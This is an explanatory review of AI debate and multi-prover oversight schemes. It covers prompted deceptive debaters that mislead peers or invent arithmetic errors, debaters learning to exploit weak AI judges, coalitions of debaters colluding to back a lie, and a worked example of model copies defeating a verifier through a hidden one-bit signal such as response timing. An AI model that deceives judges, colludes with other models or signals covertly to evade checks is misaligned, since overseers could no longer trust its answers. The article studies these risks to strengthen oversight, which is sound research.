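Disagreement resolution and debate are vulnerable to deception in different ways. Suppose Alice is right and Bob wants the judge to accept a false answer. Under disagreement resolution, Bob only has to persuade Alice, because the judge will almost certainly accept whatever they agree on. GPT-4o abandoned 86% of its right answers when it disagreed with experts who weren't trying to deceive it. In a debate, Alice can't concede, so Bob has to persuade the judge while she points out his mistakes. This helps little when the judge does no better than chance,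 as in these experiments, but it could help more as judges improve.

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested how one deceptive participant affects a cooperative discussion. Three models answered difficult math questions, then read each other's responses and revised their answers over several rounds, with no judge or reward. The researchers started with three copies of Llama 3.1 70B, then replaced one with gpt-oss-120b, which was either honest or prompted to argue confidently for a plausible wrong answer.

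In a group of three copies of Llama, 89% of the first changes of answer were to a wrong answer. The figure was 35% when the group included an honest gpt-oss-120b and 90% when it included a deceptive one. At the end of the discussion, the honest participants were right 42% of the time in the all-Llama group, 71% with the honest gpt-oss-120b and 22% with the deceptive one.

Nilayam and colleagues calculate how likely deception would have to be before adding the newcomer became a mistake. The threshold is about 98% when measured by the share of harmful changes, because the deceiver could hardly make that share any worse. For final accuracy, an honest newcomer adds 29 points and a deceptive one subtracts 20, so the threshold is 29/49, or about 59%. Someone choosing a partner for Llama could still accept a fair amount of risk by that second measure.

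An honest agent running a different model can also limit the harm a deceptive one does. When one of the three Llamas was deceptive, the honest participants moved away from the correct answer on 31% of the questions they had all answered correctly at first. Replacing one honest Llama with an honest gpt-oss-120b reduced this to 6%. The effects were in the same direction but smaller with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, in place of Llama.

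These deceivers followed a simple prompt. A model that had learned to deceive might be subtler, for example by conceding several unimportant points before insisting on the one that matters. Collaborative debate also gives an honest model little practice at resisting such tactics, because it asks the model to look for merit in the other's arguments.

Opposed rewards do not make every debater honest, but they can limit what the dishonest ones achieve. Kenton and colleagues prompted Bob to lead a deliberately weakened judge to the wrong conclusion, and training did not stop him. He invented arithmetic errors, and the judge believed him. Alice still learned to solve the problems about as accurately as she did against an ordinary Bob, even though her own prompt told her to give wrong answers.

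### Opposition as a reward signal

The strongest recent evidence for adversarial debate comes from a different task than the one Chen's and Jiang's teams studied. They tested which answer a judge would reach after a discussion, whereas in training a judge's main job is to reward good work and withhold reward from bad work. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic who was free to agree or disagree helped some weaker judges do this. Their format also avoids the forced arguments that hurt competitive debate in Chen's experiments.

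The critic helped when Claude Opus 4.6 argued before Opus 4.5, when Gemini 3.1 Pro argued before Gemini 3 Flash, and when a large Qwen model argued before a smaller one. It did not help with two other pairs, one of which had the weakest judge in the study. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them.

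The companion article, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a success and a failure. In the success, a program was supposed to build a tree, a branching network of *n* points, whose subtree sizes added up to a given number. The program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tested a tree of three points with a total of three, below the minimum of five, and rejected the program.

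In the failure case, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong answer for an input of zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, dismissed the objection with high confidence, claiming that the code handled zero as a special case, although it did not. In samples of its correct verdicts, this judge had done its own checking 82% of the time when only the solution's author argued, but 31% of the time when a critic joined in. Jiang's weak judges may have failed for similar reasons, since they also had the right answer in front of them and often chose the wrong one.

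The gain from debate depends on how well the judge does without a critic. With Qwen's models on programming problems, debate improved the judge's score by 14.0 points over hearing only the author. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the gain to 7.3 points, and a judge as strong as the debaters reduced it to 3.3. In both cases, the judge's score rose without a critic and hardly changed with one. Adding a second author arguing for a separate solution did not produce the same gain as adding a critic.

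Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Where the critic helped, the judge reached the same verdict with or without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Replies may matter more in training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism made the judge more reliable, and her accuracy on new problems nearly matched her accuracy with a normal judge and no reply. With a normal judge, the reply made no difference.

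The replies were not well argued, as Alice began writing in capitals and accusing Bob. Other training runs also produced better answers but worse arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Wells et al., 2026) found that training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

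## What changes when three or more debaters compete?

Adding a third debater can make it more likely that someone notices a flaw. If each critic has an independent 40% chance of noticing it, at least one will notice it 64% of the time with two critics and 78% of the time with three. But a critic also needs a reason to mention the flaw. Zero-sum payoffs provide that reason when there are two debaters, but a much weaker one when there are three.

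### How a silent player makes any game zero-sum

Adding a dummy player, who does nothing and receives minus the total of everyone else's payoffs, makes any game zero-sum. For example, Alice and Bob might each earn 1 point if the judge finds both of them honest, the kind of shared reward that Irving and colleagues rejected. If a third player, Carol, never speaks and loses 2 points whenever Alice and Bob earn theirs, the three payoffs always add up to zero, but Alice and Bob still have the same reason to back each other's lies.

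Two debaters whose payoffs add up to zero can't both gain by cooperating. With three, any two may gain at the third's expense, but all three can't gain at once. Any collusion that benefits some debaters must therefore hurt another, who has a reason to object. This can still protect the judge, but only if the harmed debater is able to speak and the judge can recognize a justified complaint.

### The majority game

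Coalitions are central to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games with three or more players, set out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In their simplest example, each of three players names one of the others. If two players name each other, each wins half a point and the third loses one point. Otherwise nobody wins or loses.

The same game can describe a debate if we raise the payoffs by one and double them to avoid negative numbers. Alice, Bob and Carol each answer a question. The judge can't check anything and accepts an answer if exactly two of them give it. Those two get 3 points each and the third gets nothing. If all three agree, or all three differ, each gets 2.

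All three debaters telling the truth is a Nash equilibrium, because a debater who deviates alone drops from 2 points to 0. But if Alice and Bob switch together to the same false answer, they get 3 each. Carol, who is still telling the truth, gets 0 and can get back to 2 by giving the false answer too.

Now suppose the two partners can divide their 6 points however they like. No division is stable, because some debater always gets something, and the other two can cut that debater out and share those points. If Alice and Bob take 3 each, Carol can offer Alice 4 to change sides and keep 2. Bob, left with nothing, can then offer Carol 3 to join him. That leaves Alice with nothing, so she offers Bob 4, and the cycle continues. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered such cycles one of the characteristic difficulties for any theory of social organization.

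Their solution is a set of three divisions, (3, 3, 0), (3, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3). No pair would agree to move from one of these to another, because only one debater would gain. In any other division, at least two debaters get less than 3, so those two would prefer to pair up and split the points evenly. The theory predicts how the partners will divide the points but not who they will be, and its predictions don't depend on whether the partners' answer is true.

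Even when the rules fix how a coalition splits its reward, one partner may compensate the other for staying. AI debaters can't give each other points, but those that meet repeatedly could trade support, with Alice backing Bob's answer to one question and Bob backing hers to the next.

The result changes if the judge can check something. Suppose Carol has a probability *q* of proving Alice and Bob wrong, and takes all 6 points if she succeeds. Lying together earns Alice and Bob 3(1 − *q*) points each on average, which is more than the 2 points for honesty only if *q* is below one third. Carol expects 6*q* points from trying to expose them and 2 from joining them, so she does better to go along with the lie if *q* is below one third.

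Coalitions can also form when the judge doesn't consider how many debaters support an answer. If the judge names a single winner and the three debaters are equally good, each wins a third of the time. If Alice and Bob criticize only Carol, her chance of winning could fall to almost zero, and theirs could rise to almost half each. The judge would then hear little criticism of Alice or Bob.

The prizes also matter. According to *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011), every two-player game in which players care only about how they rank is equivalent to a zero-sum game. With three debaters, a judge who gives 3 points each for first and second place and nothing for third creates the same prizes as the majority game.

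### Two opponents who can coordinate

How well a lone debater does can depend on whether the other two can coordinate in secret. Suppose Carol's argument has two weak points and she can defend only one. Alice and Bob each attack one point, and Carol loses only if they both attack the one she left open. If Alice and Bob choose independently, their best strategy is for each to toss a coin, which beats her a quarter of the time. If they secretly agree on a random point, they beat her half the time.

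Carol can therefore guarantee herself only a one in two chance of winning, although independent opponents can't hold her below three in four. In a two-player zero-sum game, these two numbers are always equal by the minimax theorem. *Approximability and parameterized complexity of minmax values* (2008) describes how they can differ with more players, and proves that even approximating the second number closely is NP-hard for three-player games. A three-player debate may therefore have no single value that a designer could use to judge whether training has succeeded.

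### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

The case for debate depends on how debaters behave at equilibrium, so it matters whether they can reach one. Irving and colleagues remarked that solving games with more than two players requires the complexity class PPAD, whereas two-player zero-sum games can be solved in polynomial time. PPAD contains the search problems that can be reduced to finding another end of a path, given one end, in a huge network where each point has at most one line in and one line out. Another end must exist, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time.

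The remark is correct, but readers may conclude from it that only the number of players matters. It compares two-player games with opposed payoffs to larger games with any payoffs, so both the number of players and the payoffs change. Considering these changes separately leads to a different conclusion.

| Players | Payoffs | Finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Two | zero-sum | polynomial time |
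| Two | general | PPAD-complete |
| Three or more | zero-sum | PPAD-complete |
| Three or more, in separate contests between pairs | zero-sum | polynomial time |
| Three or more, in separate contests between pairs | general | PPAD-complete |

PPAD-complete problems are the hardest problems in PPAD. For three or more players, the hardness results concern approximate equilibria, because an exact equilibrium can require irrational probabilities.

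Two debaters who partly share a reward can therefore already face a game of the harder kind. A third player makes zero-sum games hard because adding a dummy player turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game, so a fast method for the three-player games would also solve every two-player game.

Simplifying the payoffs does not make an equilibrium much easier to find. The 2011 survey reports that the problem remains PPAD-complete for two-player games even when every payoff is 0 or 1, so a judge who tells each debater only whether it won or lost can still create a hard game if both can win or both can lose. Accepting an approximate equilibrium may not help either. According to *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026), the problem stays PPAD-hard for some networks of two-player contests in which each player has only two moves and at most three opponents, even if players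 can fall short of their best replies by almost a twelfth of the payoff range.

These results are about the worst case, and a particular debate might be much easier. AI systems have also reached expert level in multiplayer games such as StarCraft and Quake III without anyone proving that they play an equilibrium. But strong play is not enough for debate, because the theoretical reason to expect honesty applies only at or near an equilibrium.

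Some designs with several debaters amount to two teams, such as authors against critics. If teammates can coordinate perfectly, each team acts as one player and the game is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. If they have to choose independently, finding an equilibrium becomes harder. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan, 2024) studies teams whose members play two-player games with each other and with their opponents. Earlier work had shown that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete with three teams. The paper proves that with two teams it is still hard for CLS, a class inside PPAD whose hardest problems also have no known fast algorithm.

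Their result rules out fast methods only for very precise equilibria, assuming that CLS is as hard as it seems. If the members of one team have no contests among themselves, a simple gradient method finds an equilibrium in which nobody can gain more than *ε* by deviating. The time it takes grows with 1/*ε*², so cutting *ε* to a tenth takes about a hundred times as long. An approximate equilibrium would probably be good enough for training, so this is fairly good news for team debates, at least when the list of possible moves is short.

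### A fresh pair for every step

Irving and colleagues proposed a design with many debaters, each of whom speaks only once. At step *n*, a new pair, Alice*ₙ* and Bob*ₙ*, each make a statement. The judge sees all the statements and picks a winner in each pair. Within a pair, one debater's gain is the other's loss.

In an ordinary debate, if Alice misstates a fact in her second turn, admitting it could lose her the debate, so she has a reason to defend the mistake until the end. In this design, Alice₇ gains nothing by defending what Alice₂ said. She only has to outdo Bob₇, and she can do that by admitting the mistake if the judge finds the admission more useful than Bob₇'s contribution.

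The drawback is that the judge has to grade individual statements instead of the debate as a whole, which is harder. A judge may know who won without knowing which statements were mistakes, just as a novice watching Go may know who won without knowing which moves were mistakes.

Seeing how the debate continued helps the judge somewhat with the earlier statements, but it also complicates the incentives. If the judge graded each pair only on the debate up to that point, the design would be a chain of two-player zero-sum games, because later debaters could not affect an earlier pair's result. With hindsight, a statement by Alice₇ can decide whether Alice₂ or Bob₂ wins, even though Alice₇ has no stake in that result. If two statements would serve Alice₇ equally well, her arbitrary choice between them can determine the earlier pair's winner.

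Irving and colleagues thought that the design might be stronger than two-player debate if the difficulties of judging and training could be overcome. It can reproduce any two-player debate, because the judge can give every Alice the same score, which also restores Alice₇'s motive to defend Alice₂. They knew of no natural way to reproduce a general many-player debate with only two players. This makes the larger design more general, but they did not prove that it would let a judge settle harder questions.

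### Contests between pairs

The table's exception is the polymatrix game, which can have many players and still be as easy to solve as a two-player zero-sum game. Each player takes part in several two-player contests, chooses one strategy for all of them, and earns the sum of the payoffs. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved in *On a Network Generalization of the Minmax Theorem* (2009) that if every contest is zero-sum, a computer can find a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time.

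The proof replaces the network with one game between two representatives. Each representative picks one of the original players and a move for that player. The representatives would otherwise favor the players with the most to win, so they also play a high-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors that forces them to pick every player about equally often. An equilibrium of this two-player game then yields an equilibrium of the network.

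Cai and colleagues extended the result to polymatrix games in which only the sum of all players' payoffs has to be constant. In one of their examples, evaders choose exits and inspectors guard them. In a debate version, several authors each hide one error in a chapter of a report. Each chapter is assigned to one critic, and each critic has time to check only one of their chapters. A critic gets a point for each error in the chapter they check, and an author gets a point if their error is in an unchecked chapter. The points add up to the number of authors whatever the players choose.

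Cai and colleagues' method looks for strategies that minimize the sum of each player's best possible payoff against the others' strategies. In a zero-sum game, this sum can't be negative, because the players' actual payoffs add up to zero and each player's best payoff is at least as high as its actual one. The sum is zero only when no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone, which is an equilibrium. This minimization is a linear program because a player's payoff from a given move is a sum of separate terms, one for each opponent. If the payoff depended on what two opponents did together, the calculation would multiply their probabilities and no longer be linear.

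Because the terms are separate, secret coordination also doesn't help two players keep a third player's payoff low. In a polymatrix game, Carol's average payoff depends only on how often each opponent makes each move, not on whether their choices match. So the example in which Alice and Bob had to hit the same weak point can't be a polymatrix game.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed that if every player uses a no-regret learning method, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium. A no-regret method does about as well in the long run as the best fixed strategy would have done.

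With three or more players, a player's payoff in a zero-sum game can also differ between equilibria, which can't happen with two players. Cai and colleagues give a three-player example in which Alice can only play heads. Bob plays matching pennies against both Alice and Carol with a single coin. Alice wins a point from Bob if their coins match, and Bob wins a point from Carol if theirs match. When Carol plays heads, Bob wins one contest and loses the other, so his total is zero whatever he plays. If he plays tails, Alice loses a point and Carol gains one. If he tosses the coin, Alice and Carol each average zero. Both situations are equilibria, so Alice's and Carol's payoffs depend on a choice that makes no difference to Bob.

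Carol's safest strategy in that game is to toss her coin, but no equilibrium includes it. If she tossed it, Bob would play tails to beat Alice, and Carol would then do better with heads. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, a player's safest strategy is always part of an equilibrium.

With three or more players, players can also fail to coordinate on one equilibrium. Suppose three players play matching pennies in a triangle, where each tries to match the next player and differ from the previous one. All playing heads is an equilibrium, and so is all playing tails. But if one plays tails while the other two play heads, the player trying to match the tails player loses 2 points and could win 2 by switching to tails. This problem never arises between two debaters in a zero-sum game, which was part of the argument for making debate zero-sum.

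Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's own example is closer to what could go wrong in a debate. Alice plays matching pennies with Bob for, say, 2 points and with Carol for 1. Bob and Carol also play a game for much higher stakes that rewards Bob for playing heads. Bob therefore plays heads whatever Alice does, so she wins 2 points from him and loses at most 1 to Carol. A debater with a weak argument might likewise escape scrutiny because its opponent has more to win elsewhere, even though every contest is zero-sum.

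A debate fits the polymatrix model only if the judge scores each pair of debaters separately, based only on what those two say. A judge who follows the majority breaks this condition, as does one who finds two critics together more convincing than the sum of their separate effects. The condition therefore excludes one of the main reasons for adding a critic, which is that one critic's point may make sense only in light of another's.

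### Learning when the moves are sentences

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for learning methods for games with too many moves to list, such as natural-language debates. (They are not the team that compared collaborative with competitive debate.) They studied only two-player games, but allowed any payoffs.

This work assumes an oracle, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. In practice, a capable language model would play this role. An earlier result shows that even with an exact oracle, efficient learners can do badly against some opponents when the number of moves is huge. The learner does much better if the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing.

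The algorithm uses two measures of regret. External regret is how much more a player would have earned by always making the single best move. Internal regret is how much more it would have earned by replacing one particular move with another every time it made it. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It asks the noisy oracle many times which replacement would have helped most so far, with fresh noise each time.
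2. It averages the answers into one mixed rule for replacing moves.
3. It plays a strategy that this rule would leave unchanged.

After *T* rounds, both kinds of regret are at most proportional to √(*T* ln *N*). If the sentences are 1,000 bits long, *N* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but ln *N* is only about 693. With a constant of proportionality of 1 and payoffs between 0 and 1, the average regret per round is at most 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds.

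Two players with low external regret approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a plan for both players' moves in which neither gains by deciding in advance to ignore the plan and always make one fixed move. Two players with low internal regret approach a correlated equilibrium, in which a player also can't gain by deviating after learning its own part of the plan. In a two-player zero-sum game, either kind of plan gives both players equilibrium strategies, so low external regret is enough for ordinary debate.

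With general payoffs, every Nash equilibrium is also one of these weaker equilibria. Two debaters who share a reward and always back the same lie can be in a Nash equilibrium, so low regret doesn't prevent that outcome. The guarantee also has a gap in very large games, where a player with low internal regret might still gain a lot by replacing thousands of different moves at once. The researchers closed this gap only for games in which few moves can earn a substantial reward, and they thought AI debate resembled such games.

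Their experiment tested the noise using ordinary debate. Two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo argued over 100 reading comprehension questions, one for the right answer and one for the most tempting wrong answer. A third copy, which couldn't see the passage, was the judge. The debates lasted up to five rounds, and after each round the judge gave its probability for each answer. The researchers tried adding noise to the probabilities that the debaters saw, making the debaters' wording more random, and doing both.

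All three versions increased the share of correct verdicts, and combining both changes helped most, with a *p*-value of 0.045 against the version without noise. This is weak evidence because the test was one-sided and the result would miss the usual 0.05 threshold after correcting for the three versions tried. The models date from 2023 and received no training, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. The researchers left experiments with general payoffs to future work.

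### Tests with more than two debaters

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have three or more competing debaters argue before a weaker judge. The predictions about coalitions and the hope that extra critics will catch more flaws are therefore untested for AI debaters.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested debates between two opposed AI systems and lists as a limitation that more advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge. The three models in Nilayam and colleagues' discussions influenced each other's answers, but they had no judge and no reward to compete for.

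Many other papers use the word "debate" for several models that discuss a question in turn and then take a majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this method from debate before a judge because the discussion is meant to improve the models' own answers. With a majority vote, no model has a reason to point out the others' errors. If the models were trained to be on the winning side of the vote, a model that alone knew the right answer would get more reward by giving the majority's wrong answer.

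## Can a judge gain by questioning debaters separately?

The designs so far need a debater who has a reason to expose another. A judge can also learn from debaters who have no such reason, by questioning them separately and comparing their answers. Police do this with two suspects who have agreed on an alibi. Both suspects want the alibi to hold, but neither knows what the police are asking the other.

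Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*. In complexity theory, a prover is a powerful, untrusted party, and a verifier is the limited party that checks its claims, as the judge does in a debate. Two provers want the judge to accept a claim. Beforehand, they can agree on a joint strategy and share as many random digits as they like. Once the questioning starts, they can't communicate with each other or hear each other's conversations with the judge.

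Ben-Or and colleagues wanted better foundations for cryptography. In one of their examples, a bank customer proves their identity with two cards that the bank machine keeps from communicating. They also proved that a judge who questions more than two separated provers can't settle any more problems than one who questions two.

### Checking a formula with two questions

Consider a long logical formula made up of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". Each clause has three parts and holds if at least one part is true. Alice and Bob claim that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold. If the judge asks only Alice about one clause, she can invent values that satisfy it, because any single clause is easy to satisfy. So the judge questions both provers:

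1. The judge picks a clause at random and asks Alice for the values of its three variables.
2. The judge picks one of those variables at random and asks Bob for its value, without telling him the clause.
3. The judge accepts if Alice's values satisfy the clause and Bob's value matches hers.

If a satisfying assignment exists, Alice and Bob can both answer from it and always pass. If instead every assignment fails at least a fraction *e* of the clauses, the judge can catch them. Bob hears only the name of a variable, so his possible answers form one complete assignment, and the judge picks a clause that this assignment fails with probability at least *e*. Alice must then either report values that fail the clause or disagree with Bob's assignment on at least one of its variables. The judge asks Bob about that variable at least a third of the time, so it catches the lie with probability at least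 *e*/3.

This bound can be exact. Three variables can form eight clauses, and every assignment makes exactly one of them false, so *e* is 1/8. If Bob always answers "true", the only false clause is "not *x* or not *y* or not *z*". When asked about that clause, Alice says that *x* is false. The judge then catches the pair only by picking that clause and asking Bob about *x*, which happens with probability 1/24.

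Sharing random digits doesn't help the liars. They can use the digits to choose among false assignments, but each assignment has at least an *e*/3 chance of exposing them, so a random choice of assignment does too.

The judge can repeat the check with fresh questions. If *e* is 0.1, liars survive one round with probability at most 29/30, and 100 rounds with probability at most about 3%. But *e* can be tiny. In a formula with a million clauses, the best false assignment might fail only one, and the judge would need millions of rounds. The PCP theorem solves this problem by showing that any formula can be rewritten so that, if it has no satisfying assignment, every assignment fails at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. According to the lecture notes *Lecture 26*, the theorem grew out of attempts to scale down a result about much larger problems.

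### Proofs too long to write down

Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1991) proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that two separated provers who cooperate can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in NEXP, but not to any problem outside it. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For example, a short program might describe a map with 2¹⁰⁰ regions, and the question is whether three colors are enough to give neighboring regions different colors. Nobody could write the coloring down, but two provers who know it can convince the judge that it exists.

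A judge who questions a single prover can settle only the problems in PSPACE, the same class as in standard debate. A single prover can adapt its later answers to earlier questions, but a second prover lets the judge check for this. The judge asks Alice every question, then repeats one of them, chosen at random, to Bob. Bob has heard nothing else, so his answers are equivalent to a table fixed in advance. If the judge asks Alice 100 questions and no such table would pass, each run has about a 1% chance or more of catching the lying provers. Repeating the test 500 times reduces their chance of success to less than 1%. Babai and colleagues point out that the provers may even confer between runs, because the bound applies to each new set of questions separately.

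The judge still has to find an error that may affect only one of 2¹⁰⁰ regions. Babai and colleagues make the provers extend their table to many more points, using a formula that is linear in each variable. With one variable, the formula is a straight line. Two different lines meet at most once, so tables that differ at one original point differ almost everywhere when extended. With 100 variables and 10,000 possible values for each, a single error still changes at least 99% of the extended table.

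The judge tests random points to check that the provers' answers follow such a formula. It then checks the coloring much as in the debate about counting primes. A false claim about a sum forces the prover to make a false claim about a sum with one fewer variable, and so on, until the judge can check a single value.

### Copies are harmless, but hidden channels are not

The theorem allows debaters to have a joint strategy and share random digits. Two copies of one AI model effectively have a joint strategy because they share everything they learned in training, and they can share random digits by using the same random seed. So a judge using an exact check like the one for formulas doesn't need two different models. In Chen, Niu and colleagues' collaborative debates, by contrast, copies of one model did no better than a single model.

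Even a one-bit hidden channel between the copies would destroy the guarantee. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on any assignment, and Alice can signal Bob after hearing her question. If the assignment satisfies her clause, she reports its values and sends nothing. If it doesn't, all three parts of the clause are false, so she reports all three values reversed, which makes every part true, and signals Bob. Bob then reverses the value the judge asks him for. Their answers always match and satisfy the clause, so the judge never catches them, even if their claim is false.

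Alice could send this signal by answering slowly. Babai and colleagues exclude such signals by definition, but also suggest fixing in advance who sends each message, who receives it and when. For AI systems, the designer would also have to rule out shared memory and files that both copies can edit. The judge can also pass information between the debaters. If it words Bob's question after reading Alice's reply, Bob may infer from the wording what she said. In the formula check, the judge can avoid this by choosing both questions before hearing either answer.

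### Rivals, teammates and hired experts

Separation also helps a judge whose provers are opponents. In a refereed game, two rival provers each talk privately with the judge, so neither knows what the other has heard or said. Feige and Kilian showed that rivals who can take many turns can settle any problem in EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, according to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*. Koller and Megiddo had already shown that they can't settle any problem outside EXP. If each rival answers only one question, the class of problems they can settle is PSPACE instead, according to the reference page *Class Description*.

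| What the provers want | Who hears the messages | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| To beat each other | everyone | PSPACE |
| To beat each other | only the judge, one question each | PSPACE |
| To beat each other | only the judge, many turns | EXP |
| To convince the judge together | only the judge | NEXP |
| To earn the most for themselves | only the judge | P^NEXP |

Each class contains the ones above it. Theorists expect most of them to differ, but have not proved this for every step.

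Two allied debaters questioned separately can, in theory, help a judge settle harder questions than two opponents can, partly because their best strategies are harder to compute. The linear program for two-player zero-sum games works even when the players have private information, provided they remember their own moves, and it takes time polynomial in the number of possible courses of play. A debate of polynomial length has exponentially many courses, so an exponential-time algorithm can predict the winner, and the debate cannot settle problems that need more than exponential time. No comparable method is known for teammates who hear different questions. This difficulty can also make the teammates harder to train.

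### Provers who work for pay

*Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) studies provers that each want to maximize their own payment and don't care what the others earn. In its introductory example, the judge wants to know whether the points of a network can be colored with three colors so that no line connects two points of the same color.

1. The judge asks Alice. If she says no, she gets $1 and the game ends.
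2. If she says yes, she must provide a coloring, which the judge doesn't read.
3. The judge asks Bob whether the coloring is valid. If he says yes, he gets $1 and Alice gets $2.
4. If he says no, he must name a line whose ends have the same color, and the judge looks up those two colors. If he is right, he gets $2 and Alice gets nothing. If he is wrong, he gets nothing and Alice gets $2.

If the coloring is valid, Bob earns $1 by agreeing and nothing by objecting. If it is invalid, he earns $2 by objecting and $1 by agreeing. Alice can therefore expect him to tell the truth. If a valid coloring exists, she earns $2 by providing it and $1 by denying that one exists. If none exists, she earns $1 by saying so and nothing by making one up. Both provers therefore earn the most by telling the truth, and the judge reads only two colors.

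Bob has the same job as the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Here, Bob's reward for exposing a mistake is twice his reward for endorsing it, and the judge can always recognize a valid objection.

A less reliable judge would require different payments. Suppose a true objection convinces the judge with probability *r*, a false one does so with probability *f*, and Bob earns *B* dollars for a successful objection. He objects only to wrong answers if

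*f* × *B* < 1 < *r* × *B*.

If *r* is 0.4 and *f* is 0.1, a true objection is worth only $0.80 on average, so the $2 reward is too small, but $5 would work. Alice's $2 payment for an accepted answer would also have to change, because a lie would earn her $2 × 0.6 = $1.20 on average, more than the $1 for an honest no. Paying her $1.50 instead reduces this to $0.90. So suitable payments exist whenever true objections are more convincing than false ones, whereas Demski's score required them to be twice as convincing. But the designer has to know roughly how often each kind succeeds, and training could change those rates.

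The payments also work only if the provers care little about each other's pay. If they pooled their pay, they would earn $3 when Bob approved a false coloring and $2 when he exposed it. If Bob puts a weight *w* on Alice's pay and 1 − *w* on his own, he exposes her only if *w* is less than one third. Copies of one model would therefore be a risk here if each valued the other's reward, whereas the formula check works even when the provers have the same goal.

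### How the equilibrium and the utility gap work

When messages are private, a prover may not know which earlier moves led to the question it is answering. Game theorists usually handle this by specifying what each player believes about those moves. Chen, McCauley and Singh use a stricter concept, the strong sequential equilibrium. It requires that at any point the players would never reach in equilibrium, a prover's reply is the best one whatever the prover believes about the earlier moves.

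A game can have several such equilibria, including some in which one prover can't profitably correct a wrong answer because the others would also answer wrongly. Chen, McCauley and Singh therefore start with the smallest self-contained parts of the game and work up to the whole. In each part, they keep only equilibria that pay every prover acting there at least as much as any other remaining equilibrium. They call the equilibria left at the end dominant. A protocol is correct if it has at least one dominant equilibrium and the judge gets the right answer in all of them.

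This is a lot to expect from trained models. A model gets little practice in situations that its opponents never create, so its replies there may be poor. Training may also reach an equilibrium that gives the provers less reward than another would.

A prover might also ignore a very small loss in payment. With payments scaled to lie between −1 and 1, a protocol has a utility gap of *u* if, whenever the final answer is wrong, some prover lost more than 1/*u* by deviating from the dominant equilibrium in a part of the game that the players reached. A smaller *u* is therefore a stronger guarantee, since a *u* of one million only ensures a loss of more than one millionth.

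Payments can let the judge trust a no as well as a yes. Suppose the judge asks Bob and Carol a yes-or-no question from NEXP. If Bob says no, each gets 0.5. If he says yes, the judge runs a two-prover proof, and each gets 1 if the judge accepts it and −1 if not. When the true answer is yes, proving it earns them 1 each. When it is no, the judge accepts a false proof at most a third of the time, so claiming yes earns them at most −1/3 each on average. In an ordinary two-prover proof, the judge can't conclude that the answer is no when the provers fail to prove a yes, because they may not be trying. Here their no is believable because they would earn more by proving a yes if they could.

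Suppose an algorithm needs the answers to 100 such questions, and each question may depend on earlier answers. Alice writes down all 100 answers and the final result. The judge checks that the result follows from the answers, picks one question at random, and has Bob and Carol settle it. Alice earns 1 if her answer matches theirs and 0 otherwise, so a single wrong answer lowers her expected reward by 0.01.

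P^NEXP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve this way, by requesting answers to NEXP questions. Chen, McCauley and Singh proved that protocols with a polynomial utility gap can solve exactly these problems. With a constant gap, protocols can solve only the problems that need a constant number of NEXP answers. With an exponential gap, they can solve a larger class, but Chen, McCauley and Singh concede that such protocols aren't meaningful because they rely on exponentially small differences in pay.

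They explain that provers rewarded as a team can't handle questions that depend on earlier answers, because the team could answer one question wrongly to get more reward on later ones. For training, even a polynomial gap may be too large. In the example with 100 questions, Alice's single wrong answer would go unpunished 99 times out of 100, and she could learn from the remaining case only if the rest of her reward had almost no noise.

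### Training neural networks as provers

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained neural networks to act as provers and verifiers. Their nip protocol has one prover, and their mnip protocol has two separated provers. In both, the verifier learns which questions to ask.

Let *c* be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and *s* its highest error rate on any false claim. The verifier tries to minimize *c* + *s*. In mnip, both provers try to minimize *c* − *s*, which means getting the verifier to accept both true and false claims. The protocol is a valid proof system if *c* + *s* is less than 1 for any pair of dishonest provers. Error rates of 0.4 and 0.5 would be enough, because the verifier could become more reliable by repeating the procedure many times.

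Hammond and Adam-Day proved that a strategy is a valid two-prover proof system if and only if it is an approximate *correlated Stackelberg equilibrium* led by the verifier. In this equilibrium, the provers respond to the verifier's strategy with the best joint plan against it, which may use shared random digits. It is not enough for each prover's strategy to be the best reply to the other's, because a verifier might withstand two provers who choose independently but fail against two who coordinate.

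The theorem describes what training should aim for, but does not show that training can achieve it. In slides for a 2025 conference, Hammond and Adam-Day wrote that these Stackelberg equilibria are challenging to reach and that training algorithms still needed much progress. Their experiments used ordinary training methods instead of ones designed to find them.

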